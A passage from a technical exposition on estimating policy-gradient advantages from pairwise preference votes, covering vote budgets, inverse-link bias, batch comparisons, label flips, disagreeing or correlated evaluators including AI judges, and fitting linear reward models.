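For the running example, suppose that return differences have a variance of 0.5. This holds if the two returns in a pair are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, a wide spread for returns between 0 and 2. The permitted error of 0.1 can be split into 0.02 for truncation, 0.05 for bias and 0.03 for noise.

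- Truncation: $2 \times 0.9^H \le 0.02$ gives $H = 44$. With the doubled bound, it would be 51.
- Bias: $69.1/(8M) \le 0.05$ gives $M = 173$.
- Noise: the votes add a variance of at most $9.52^2/(4 \times 173) = 0.13$, so $N = (0.5 + 0.13)/0.03^2$, or about 700.

One update then takes $50 \times 700 = 35{,}000$ trajectories and $40 \times 700 \times 173$ judgements, which is nearly 5 million.

Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ requires seven more steps per trajectory, twice as many votes per pair and about four times as many pairs. The number of judgements therefore grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Under the older bound on the vote error, the number of votes per pair, $M$, grows faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the number of judgements would grow slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^4$.

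As with visible rewards, most problems are much easier than the worst case. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the benchmark with nearly independent states, $S^2$ is only about 0.03. The votes are nearly even, so the slope of the inverse link is close to 4 and the bias is almost zero. About 35 pairs with 25 votes each are enough to estimate one advantage, or 35,000 judgements for all 40. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from the votes rather than the trajectories.

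### A guarantee for all 40 advantages

The budget of 5 million judgements limits the average size of the error but doesn't guarantee that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. If truncation and bias both reach their limits in the same direction, noise of one standard deviation in that direction is enough to push an estimate's error past 0.1. This would happen to about 16% of estimates, or about six of the 40.

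Chen and colleagues need more certainty, because their algorithm uses estimated safety margins to decide how far the policy can safely move. They surround each margin, which they estimate from absolute judgements, with an interval of half-width

$$w_c = B\gamma^H + \frac{L_2}{8M} + (B+L)\sqrt{\frac{2\iota}{N}}, \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{2(2m+1)}{\delta} + \frac14,$$

where $m$ is the number of safety constraints. The first two terms are the truncation error and the bias. The third replaces the standard deviation with Hoeffding's inequality. Every true difference from the threshold is at most $B$ in size, and no inverted share is off by more than $L$, so each inverted share lies between $-(B+L)$ and $B+L$. At each update the algorithm estimates $m$ margins, $m$ gradients for the constraints and one for the reward. If each of these $2m+1$ estimates fails with probability at most $\delta/(2m+1)$,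 all of them are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

To meet the guarantee for one constraint in the running example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and the same division of the error, the formula requires about 1.5 million trajectories with 173 judgements each. In Chen and colleagues' synthetic experiment, where $B + L$ is about 795, the noise term alone would be about 60 with 2,048 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, while the safety margins at the start were between 0.26 and 0.52.

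The same argument works for advantages, since the two trajectories in a pair also differ by at most $B$. For 95% confidence in all 40, each estimate can fail with probability 0.05/40. The number of pairs depends on how one bounds the noise:

| How the noise is bounded | Pairs per advantage | Judgements per update |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, with the range $\pm(B+L)$ | 2.2 million | 15 billion |
| Hoeffding, with the actual range | 161,000 | 1.1 billion |
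| Bernstein | 11,400 | 79 million |
| Normal approximation | 7,300 | 51 million |

The first row uses a range of ±11.5, but in the running example even a unanimous panel produces an estimate of only 3.14. Using the actual range lowers the number of pairs by a factor of 13. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which helps because the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.8 and rarely come near the ends of the range. The normal approximation is reasonable for averages over thousands of pairs, though it isn't a strict guarantee. Being certain about all 40 advantages takes about ten times as many judgements as the first budget.

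### More pairs or more votes?

The division into 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 was arbitrary, and a different one nearly halves the number of judgements. To find the best, suppose that generating one pair of trajectories costs as much as $\kappa$ judgements. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the error left after truncation, here 0.08. Each advantage then costs

$$N(\kappa + M), \qquad \text{with} \quad N = \frac{S^2 + L^2/(4M)}{\big(\varepsilon' - L_2/(8M)\big)^2}.$$

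If there were no bias, the cost would be lowest at

$$M = \sqrt{\kappa\,\frac{L^2}{4S^2}}.$$

If generating a pair of trajectories uses as much of the budget as one judgement, this gives about seven judgements per pair. Once a pair has a few judgements, judging a new pair provides more information than judging the same pair again, and it also helps average out the randomness in the trajectories. But with seven judgements per pair, the bound on the bias is 1.2, so the bias determines how many judgements each pair needs.

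Consider the case where trajectories are free and the noise from the votes is small compared with the variation between runs. The cost is then proportional to $M/(\varepsilon' - L_2/(8M))^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{L_2}{8M} = \frac{\varepsilon'}{3}.$$

The best plan uses a third of the remaining error for bias and two thirds for noise, whereas the first budget used more for bias than for noise. In the running example the rule gives 324 votes per pair. Including the noise from the votes raises this to about 350. If trajectories cost something, it pays to collect still more votes on each pair:

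| Cost of a pair, in judgements | Votes per pair | Pairs per advantage | Judgements per update | Trajectories per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 185 | 2.6 million | 9,250 |
| 100 | 415 | 159 | 2.6 million | 7,950 |
| 1,000 | 715 | 116 | 3.3 million | 5,800 |

Raising the votes per pair from 173 to 350 reduces the number of pairs needed from about 700 to 185, because a smaller bias allows more noise. The total number of judgements also falls, so using 173 votes per pair is wasteful whatever pairs and judgements cost. The number of votes doesn't have to be exact, since going from 350 to 415 per pair hardly changes the total number of judgements.

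Longer trajectories help in the same way. Running 80 steps instead of 44 nearly eliminates the truncation error. With about 290 votes on each of 120 pairs, one update then takes 1.4 million judgements instead of 2.6 million. This assumes evaluators can judge 80 steps as easily and accurately as 44, which is doubtful if they have to watch a video.

A 95% guarantee for all 40 advantages requires about ten times as many pairs, by the normal approximation, but the best number of votes per pair stays the same. One update then needs 27 million judgements and 96,000 trajectories. With visible rewards and the same variance, about 41,000 trajectories would be enough.

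Absolute judgements also reduce the evaluators' work. An advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so one can estimate $Q(s,a) - b$ and $V(s) - b$ separately, where $b$ is the evaluators' threshold, and subtract. The threshold cancels, so the designer doesn't need to know it. With a threshold of 1, about 130 votes on each of 185 trajectories per batch give the same accuracy. Over 50 batches, that is 1.2 million judgements, less than half of the 2.6 million comparisons, and each judgement involves only one trajectory. However, the calculation assumes that all evaluators apply the same threshold and answer as consistently as when comparing.

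### Why the votes must be inverted before averaging

Pooling the votes from all $N$ pairs and applying the inverse link once, to the overall share, can reverse the sign of an advantage, although it is simpler and no pair needs a large panel. This happens in the earlier example of an action that earns 2 in 22% of runs, and the reversal can be much larger with a wider range of returns.

Suppose that returns can reach 10, five times the range of the running example. A risky action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its average return is 1. A safe action always earns 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the risky action's share of the votes is

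$$0.1\,\sigma(9.5) + 0.9\,\sigma(-0.5) = 0.100 + 0.340 = 0.44.$$

The risky action has twice the average return but wins only 0.44 of the votes. The log-odds of 0.44 are −0.24, so pooling estimates the action's advantage as −0.24 when the true value is 0.5. More votes and pairs only bring the estimate closer to −0.24.

Inverting the link function before averaging gives the right answer if the panels are large enough. A tenth of the pairs have a difference of 9.5 and the rest have −0.5, so the average is $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5$. The two methods disagree because the link function flattens out at large differences. When the risky action wins by 9.5, virtually all evaluators vote for it, and nearly as many do when it wins by 5.

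With small panels, inverting first can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the risky action earns 5 with probability 0.1 and the safe action always earns 0.6, so the risky action is worse by 0.1 on average. When the risky action succeeds, it leads by 4.4, and a panel of 100 is unanimous about 30% of the time. If the algorithm limits the share so that each unanimous vote is recorded as a lead of 10, the average estimate for pairs in which the risky action succeeds is about 5.9, and the risky action appears better by about 0.04.

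### Comparing batches instead of single trajectories

One remedy is to let the evaluators do the averaging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) ask a person which of two batches of trajectories has the higher average return, and assume that the person always answers correctly.

Their motivating example also has a safe and a risky action. The safe action always earns 1. The risky one earns a large reward $D$ with probability $1/D$ and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If $D = 10$ and the usual reward is 0.9, the risky action averages 1.81, but an evaluator who never makes mistakes prefers it in only 10% of single comparisons. Bradley–Terry evaluators would prefer it 53% of the time, because they still choose it almost half the time when it earns 0.1 less. Their choices are less consistent when the rewards are closer, so they give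 information about the size of a difference that error-free answers about single pairs don't.

Batches solve the problem because the average of many returns approaches the expectation. In the earlier choice between a 10% chance of 10 and a sure 0.5, a single success raises the risky option's average above 0.5 in any batch of up to 19 trajectories. The chance of at least one success in $K$ trajectories is $1 - 0.9^K$, which first exceeds one half at $K = 7$ and reaches 86% at $K = 19$. Larger batches don't improve steadily on this. A batch of 21 needs two successes, so the chance that its average exceeds 0.5 is only 64%.

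The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, called BSAD, searches for the best action in every state, starting with the last step of an episode and working backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. It explores the earlier steps in a way that reaches all the states at the current step often enough.
2. In each state, it picks a leading action that has not yet clearly lost to any other, and runs $K$ episodes with it. After that action, it follows the best policy already found for the later steps.
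3. It picks the challenger with the best plausible chance of beating the leader, given the comparisons so far, and runs $K$ episodes with that action.
4. It asks the evaluator which batch was better.
5. When one action in every state has a win rate reliably above one half against all its rivals, it moves back one step.

The number of episodes is of the order

$$\frac{H^3 K\, |\mathcal S|\, |\mathcal A|^3}{(\Delta\, q)^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

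Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which the best action's chance of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half. The factor $q$ is the probability of reaching the least accessible state under the policy most likely to reach it.

Larger batches require more episodes per comparison, but they also increase $\Delta$, which is squared in the formula. In the example with the sure 0.5, $\Delta$ is only 0.02 with batches of 7 and 0.36 with batches of 19, so the formula gives a reduction in the number of episodes by a factor of about 100. The number of judgements falls by a factor of nearly 300, because the algorithm uses only one judgement every $2K$ episodes.

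BSAD finds the best action but doesn't estimate the size of its advantage, so it replaces policy gradient training and can't be used to compute policy gradient updates. If evaluators always answer correctly, the size can't be recovered from comparisons of large batches, because the better action wins every comparison whether its advantage is 0.1 or 1.

We can recover the size of the advantage if the evaluators are noisy. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the difference between the two batch averages. For large batches, this difference is close to $A(s,a)$ for every pair, so the share of votes pooled across pairs is close to $\sigma(A(s,a))$. We can then estimate the advantage by applying $\sigma^{-1}$ once to the pooled share, and each pair of batches needs only one vote.

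In the running example, with return differences of variance 0.5 and advantages no larger than 0.5, batches of 10 keep the remaining bias below 0.01. About 870 judgements per advantage are then enough, or 35,000 per update, compared with 2.6 million for single pairs. A factor of about 11 in this 75-fold reduction arises only because the 2.6 million figure uses worst-case constants, and batching accounts for the remaining factor of about 7. However, batching requires 435,000 trajectories per update instead of 9,250, so it suits tasks where trajectories are easy to generate and evaluators' answers are scarce.

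In this plan, each judgement covers 20 trajectories, and it is uncertain whether people can give such answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing batches shouldn't be essentially harder than comparing single trajectories, as long as the batches are not unbearably large. Their example is someone who watches several drone flights under each policy and judges success rate and stability. But a batch has to be large enough to contain the rare events that matter. For example, if a risky action yields 1,000 once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise, a batch needs about 700 runs before that action beats a sure 0.5 more than half the time.

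The evaluator must also weigh one large success against many small failures in proportion to their returns. Pairing up the trajectories and counting which batch wins more often brings back the majority problem. If one action has a 10% chance of returning 10 and otherwise returns 0, while the other always returns 0.5, the safe action wins nine out of ten pairings on average, even though its expected return is lower. Larger batches would only make this wrong answer more certain.

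## When evaluators do not answer as the model assumes

Every budget so far assumes that evaluators vote independently, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives. Real evaluators have different preferences, sometimes press the wrong key, and overlook the same mistakes as each other. More judgements average out some of the resulting error, but the rest is a fixed error that remains however many judgements are collected.

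### Random flips

Suppose each vote has a probability $\eta$ of coming out the wrong way round, whatever the pair. If a fraction $p$ of evaluators prefer the first trajectory, its expected share of the votes is

$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p.$$

In the running example, a trajectory whose return is higher by 2 should win 88.1% of the votes. With 10% of votes flipped, it wins 80.5%, which the inverse link (the log-odds) converts to an estimated difference of 1.42. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this error. Even an enormous difference would win only 90% of the votes, which converts to an estimate of 2.2.

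Flipped answers shrink large differences in return proportionally more than small ones. With 10% flips, small differences shrink by 20% and a difference of 2 shrinks by 29%. If all differences shrank by the same factor, flips would only shorten the policy update. The earlier action that earns 2 in 22% of runs, against a usual return of 0.4, has a true advantage of 0.04. Its estimated advantage tends to 0.012 with 10% flips and to zero with 20% flips.

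A designer who knows $\eta$ can correct for flipped votes by computing $(\tilde p - \eta)/(1-2\eta)$ before applying the inverse link. The division also magnifies the noise in the vote share by a factor of 1.25 when $\eta$ is 10%, so an evenly split pair needs $1.25^2 \approx 1.6$ times as many votes for the same accuracy. Lopsided pairs need a larger increase, because flips add dissenting votes where there were few.

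| Flip rate | 0.5 is read as | 2 is read as | Votes after correction, even pair | Votes after correction, difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 1.68 | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.42 | × 1.6 | × 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.99 | × 2.8 | × 5.2 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.63 | × 6.3 | × 13.5 |

Guaranteeing that bias stays within 0.05 now requires 270 votes per pair instead of 173. It also requires the tangent extension, because a unanimous panel has a corrected share of 112.5%, and log-odds are undefined for shares above 100%.

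### What theory guarantees about flips

The same correction works inside a training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. If $\ell$ is the loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite label, they minimise

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell - \eta\,\ell'}{1-2\eta}.$$

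When the loss is averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the clean loss. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features and the data cover those features well, the error is at most a constant times $\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. With 10% of labels flipped ($\eta = 0.1$), keeping the same bound requires 1.56 times as many labelled pairs, the same factor as for a single evenly matched pair.

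The proof assumes that the designer knows the flip rate. The designer can't estimate it from votes on one pair, because a share of 80.5% fits a difference of 2 with 10% flips as well as a difference of 1.42 with none. Correcting for the wrong rate can give a worse estimate than not correcting at all. If the true rate is 5% and the designer corrects for 10%, a difference of 2 comes out as 2.56, while the uncorrected estimate is 1.68. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation.

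Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) show that methods that have to find the flipped labels themselves still have much room for improvement. The paper's method had relative errors of 0.285, 0.398 and 0.612 at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, barely below the 0.289, 0.404 and 0.634 of an older robust method. In one comparison, methods that assumed a positive flip rate had errors between 0.25 and 0.72, against 0.16 without the assumption. According to the paper, when flips are independent of the features and the features are Gaussian, ordinary DPO still finds the right direction for its parameters but gets their scale wrong.

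Real evaluators probably make more mistakes on hard pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models this by making labels less likely to be flipped the further a pair is from the decision boundary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a separate model of the flips and proves that its corrected loss has the same minimiser as the loss on clean data. However, its guarantee that the flip model converges quickly assumes an accurate initial reward model or policy, which is what the labels were meant to be used to train.

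Evaluators may also favour whichever trajectory they see first, which is easier to handle. Suppose they wrongly choose the first trajectory 15% of the time when the second is better, and wrongly choose the second 5% of the time when the first is better. Showing each pair in random order then gives a single flip rate of 10%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves the corresponding result for training losses.

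### Evaluators who want different things

Flips are mistakes, but evaluators can also disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose half of them see the first trajectory as better by 2 and the other half see it as worse by 1. The average difference is 0.5. The share of votes tends to

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(2) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-1) = 0.575,$$

and the inverse link turns this into 0.30.

The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If a quarter of evaluators see a lead of 2 and the rest see a deficit of 0.6, the average is +0.05, but the estimate tends to −0.06. This happens because the link function flattens at large differences, as with the risky actions earlier.

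A reward model fitted to the pooled votes has the same problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks alternatives by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other alternatives, rather than by average utility.

One vote per person can't solve this, however many people vote, because a population in which everyone sees a difference of 0.30 produces the same votes as the divided population above. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that unlabelled single votes can't be used to sort evaluators into groups either. With several votes from each person, though, one can invert the link for each person and then average the results.

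Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many votes that takes. They want to rank language models by average utility when the smallest gap between two models is $\varepsilon$. If each person's estimate is limited to the possible range, the number of votes per person has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their better estimator replaces the log-odds of $W$ wins in $m$ votes by a difference of harmonic sums,

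$$\hat x = \Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1W\Big) - \Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m-W}\Big).$$

Its expectation is the first $m$ terms of a series for the true difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x] = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The missing terms shrink exponentially with $m$, so on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ votes are enough. For the population split between +2 and −1, the average is 0.15 with one vote per person, 0.32 with four, 0.41 with eight and 0.48 with sixteen.

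They also prove that no method can do better than $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. As with the bias of small panels, this is because the expected value of any statistic computed from $m$ votes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$. Two populations with the same first $m$ moments of $p$ are therefore indistinguishable from $m$ votes each, yet their average log-odds can have opposite signs.

The harmonic estimator is useful even when evaluators all agree. In the running example, 16 votes per pair keep its bias within 0.05, whereas the tangent bound required 173. If the error is divided as in the first budget, one policy update would take about 720,000 judgements instead of nearly 5 million.

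Few people will answer the same question 16 times. Aiyer and Shao also give a randomised version of their method that asks most people once or twice and a few people many times, and gives more weight to the rarer later answers. In their simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 votes per person on average. But public data rarely allow even this. The early chatbot arena data they cite contain 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three per user, and those votes are not on the same pair. The theory also requires a person who sees the same pair again to answer independently of their first answer, with the same probabilities. Someone who repeats their first answer from memory adds no information.

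### Votes that share errors

Evaluators who watch the same video may all miss a stumble that the camera angle hides. Their votes on that pair are then correlated. If each vote has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $M$ votes has variance

$$\frac{v}{M}\,\big(1 + (M-1)\rho\big), \qquad \text{so } M \text{ votes are worth} \quad \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, 64 votes are worth 4.7, and no panel, however large, is worth more than $1/\rho = 5$. The first ten votes are already worth 3.6.

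Judging more pairs averages out shared errors that differ from pair to pair. It does not remove the bias of the inverse link, which depends on the noise within each pair. If every vote on its own still follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the shared influence makes the vote probability vary between pairs according to a beta distribution, the tangent extension estimates a difference of 1 as about 1.2, even with unlimited votes. Neither more votes nor more pairs will remove a shared error that is the same on every pair, such as everyone overrating fast movement.

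The best measurements of correlated votes come from AI judges, language models that make the comparisons instead of people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs with reference answers, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent votes. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes.

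Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, similarly found that nine models from seven families, used as judges, gave about 2.2 effective votes on a language inference task and 2.0 on pairwise preferences. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and on the preference task the best single judge scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote.

Correlations of this kind can overstate how much evaluators depend on one another, because independent evaluators also err together on hard pairs. In the running example, if half the pairs in a test set are nearly even and half differ by 2, independent Bradley–Terry evaluators err on about 50% of the nearly even pairs and 12% of the others, so their errors have a correlation of 0.17 across the whole set. The effect also appears in Kohli's estimate for people, where panels of ten labels, drawn independently for each item from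 the 100 that people had given, score only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Difficulty explains little of the correlation between AI judges, however. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The correlation between stronger judges stayed at 0.47 after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the weaker ones. AI judges are therefore a poor source of the large panels that the inverse link needs. Changing the prompt doesn't produce new votes, and Hossain and colleagues found that retraining a judge from a different random seed added only 0.11 of a vote.

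### A wrong link function

The link function may be wrong. An error in its scale is harmless because it multiplies every estimated difference by the same number, but an error in its shape matters, mostly for large differences. The table shows the estimates that the logistic inverse with tangents gives when votes follow two other links, both scaled to match the logistic function near zero.

| True difference | Read as, if the true link is linear | Read as, if the true link is the probit |
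|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 2.13 |

The choice of link function hardly matters for pairs of similar quality. The logistic function and the probit, which follows from normally distributed evaluator biases, stay close over the whole range of the running example. They diverge beyond that range, where a difference of 5 under the probit has log-odds of about 7.1. The linear link causes a larger error. The estimate for the action with a true advantage of 0.04 would tend to 0.16, because the inversion exaggerates the rare large win. Flips have the opposite effect on the same action.

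Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough. This is true for picking the best of several finished responses. But a policy gradient averages over uncertain outcomes, and that average can change sign when a transformation stretches some reward differences more than others.

One solution is to use only the sign of the comparison. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) compares batches of trajectories from the current policy and a slightly altered one, and moves towards whichever wins more votes. Zhang and Ying prove that the method converges for any smooth, increasing, symmetric link function with a positive slope at zero, even if its formula is unknown. But the method discards the size of the difference, and it can't distinguish policies that are too similar for the batches to separate.

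They tested the sign-based method on two simulated robots with votes generated from a linear link, while the competing methods assumed a logistic one. Switching from logistic to linear votes reduced the return of their earlier method, which uses the inverse link, by 22% on one robot (from 1,734 to 1,346) and 8% on the other. The sign-based method's return fell by 3% and 2%. They attribute the earlier method's larger losses to assuming the wrong link, but this is hard to reconcile with the design. Each update used a single pair of trajectories, and if that pair received one binary answer, as the description suggests, the inverse link can only return a fixed positive or negative number. The two methods would then differ only in step length.

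### How much people and AI judges agree

Several recent papers report how often evaluators agree. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people each compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and could declare ties. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether responses broke a given rule, with two of them judging each of 90 items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had one expert classify 320 responses to users who disagreed with a model, and a second expert classify 100 of them. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) had experts and AI judges assess recommendations for improving software.

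| Task | People with people | AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring one of two dialogues | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Spotting a broken rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Classifying the outcome of a dispute | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Assessing design recommendations | 0.72 | 0.48, or 0.59 with a newer model |

The 0.64 in the first row measures agreement with the majority judgement of three people, which is less noisy than any one person's, so it doesn't show that the AI judge was better than a person. In the last row, the AI judge at first approved 43% of the recommendations it should have rejected. Adding a one-sentence request for caution raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48.

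Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent evaluators who see a pair in random order have an expected kappa of $(2p-1)^2$. This is 0 for an evenly matched pair and 0.58 for a difference of 2, the largest in the running example. The human agreement in the table is about as high as the example allows, or higher, which suggests that these test items were fairly clear-cut. But kappa can't show why people disagree. Flipping 10% of the answers would lower 0.58 to 0.37, differing tastes would also lower it, and shared errors would raise it.

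Agreement also varies widely between items, which averages don't show. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. The AI judge did better where people agreed more. For *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people rated 23 pairs, and agreement ranged from 40% to 100% by pair. Nearly all the pairs were chosen because AI judges disagreed about them, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such pairs are.

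Disagreement over details matters less when a fixed rule combines several ratings into one preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four AI judges rate legal answers separately. Across judges, 91.7% of the resulting preferences favored the same answer, and 1.2% reversed.

None of these figures concerns trajectories of a robot or a simulated agent. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) did have people judge such trajectories. Its algorithm chose the pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed most, and the two clips often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh added a button to skip a pair and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs, but people still gave inconsistent answers. If people skip pairs when they are unsure, the remaining votes are more one-sided than the model predicts, so the inverse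 link overestimates the difference.

### Checks on the labels

To detect both flips and differing tastes, the designer can collect repeated labels on a small subset of pairs, showing each pair to the same evaluator twice, a few days apart and in reversed order, and also to other evaluators. If all evaluators share the same preferences and their answers vary only by random noise, one evaluator's two answers conflict as often as the answers of two different people. In the population split between +2 and −1, the same person's answers conflict 30% of the time and two people's answers 49% of the time. A few hundred repeats are enough to detect this difference.

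If evaluators have settled opinions, as in Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, one person's two answers to the same question conflict only when exactly one is flipped. The probability of this is $2\eta(1-\eta)$, or 18% for a flip rate of 10%. With 400 repeated questions, the designer could estimate that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. If people decide afresh each time, this check can't separate flips from ordinary randomness. If some evaluators are careless, the designer can also estimate each person's reliability. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes CrowdBT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each evaluator a separate probability of agreeing with the true preference.

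A calibration curve shows how the share of votes for the higher-return trajectory changes with the difference in return. It requires pairs whose returns the designer knows, for instance from a simulated task with a programmed reward. With 10% flips the curve levels off at 90%, and with a linear link it is straight. About 160 votes on pairs that differ by 2 are usually enough to distinguish a true share of 80.5% from the model's prediction of 88.1%. Known returns are also the only protection against a bias that all evaluators share, because their votes may fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly with the wrong rewards. Without known returns, the designer can use differences predicted by a reward model and check them on fresh labels, but a bad curve may then result from errors in the reward model.

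The remaining check needs no known returns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly when the odds for each pair are a ratio of two positive scores, one per item. For any three trajectories the scores cancel, so the log-odds of 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1 must add up to zero. If each of these wins has a probability of 60%, the sum is 1.22, and about 70 votes per pair are usually enough to detect that it is not zero.

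Milder violations are much harder to detect. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 2, and 10% of votes are flipped. The estimated difference in return is then 0.78 for each pair one unit apart and 1.42 for the pair two units apart. If the model held, the two smaller differences would add up to the larger one. Their sum exceeds it by only 0.14, and detecting that discrepancy takes about 6,600 votes on each of the three pairs.

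The designer should run this test separately for each starting state or prompt, because pooling comparisons across them can hide the cycles the test is meant to detect. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) found that one language model beat every other when comparisons were pooled over a whole benchmark, but individual prompts often had no such winner.

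## Fitting a reward model and computing values from it

Unlike the direct route, a reward model can work with one vote per pair. It assumes that the same features of behaviour earn the same reward wherever they occur, so a vote on one pair also provides information about the others.

### One vote per pair

The simplest reward model is linear. The designer describes each state–action pair by a list $\phi(s,a)$ of $k$ numbers, called features, and assumes that $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $w$ is an unknown list of weights. Let $z$ be the discounted sum of the features along trajectory $\tau_1$ minus the same sum along trajectory $\tau_0$. The return difference is then $w \cdot z$.

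Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the recorded votes most probable. If $y_i$ is 1 when $\tau_1$ wins the $i$-th of $n$ votes and 0 when it loses, the best weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - \sigma(\hat w \cdot z_i)\big)\, z_i = 0.$$

This equation compares votes with predicted probabilities, so it uses the link function and not its inverse. Each vote is 0 or 1, but its expected value is the true probability. The remaining bias shrinks as the total number of labels grows, even if each pair gets only one vote.

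The earlier action earns 2 in 22% of runs and nothing otherwise, against a usual return of 0.4, so its true advantage is +0.04. With one vote per pair, the direct route estimated this advantage as −0.016. A reward model can recover the true value if one of its features records whether the run succeeded. The action wins 83% of votes when it succeeds and 40% when it fails, and the fit converts these shares into differences in return of 1.6 and −0.4. Their average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is +0.04. About 12,000 votes, one per pair, reduce the standard deviation of this estimate to 0.02.

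Without features, one vote per pair would be far too few. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses takes at least on the order of $N \ln N$ comparisons. They trace the use of features to Springall, who in 1973 wrote each competitor's score as a weighted sum of known characteristics, which turns the problem into ordinary logistic regression.

### How accurate the fitted weights are

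Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights. If the labelled pairs cover every feature, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w - w\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\,L\,\sqrt{\frac{k + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

$C$ is an unspecified constant and $L$ is the largest slope of the inverse link, which is 9.52 in the running example. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the labelled data determine how much each weight's error counts. Written out,

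$$\|\hat w - w\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat w - w)\cdot z_i\big)^2,$$

which is the mean squared error of the predicted return differences on the labelled pairs. An error in a weight that hardly affects those pairs hardly counts.

A short argument explains the form of the bound. The fit minimises a loss, the average negative log-likelihood. Where the loss curves steeply, the votes determine the weights well. Its curvature depends on the slope of the link function, which is at least $1/L$ over the possible range. Noise in the votes moves the minimum away from the true weights. Each vote has variance at most 1/4, and there are $k$ weights to disturb, so the mean squared size of this push is at most $k/(4n)$. Dividing the push by the curvature gives

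$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - w\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; \frac{L^2 k}{4n},$$

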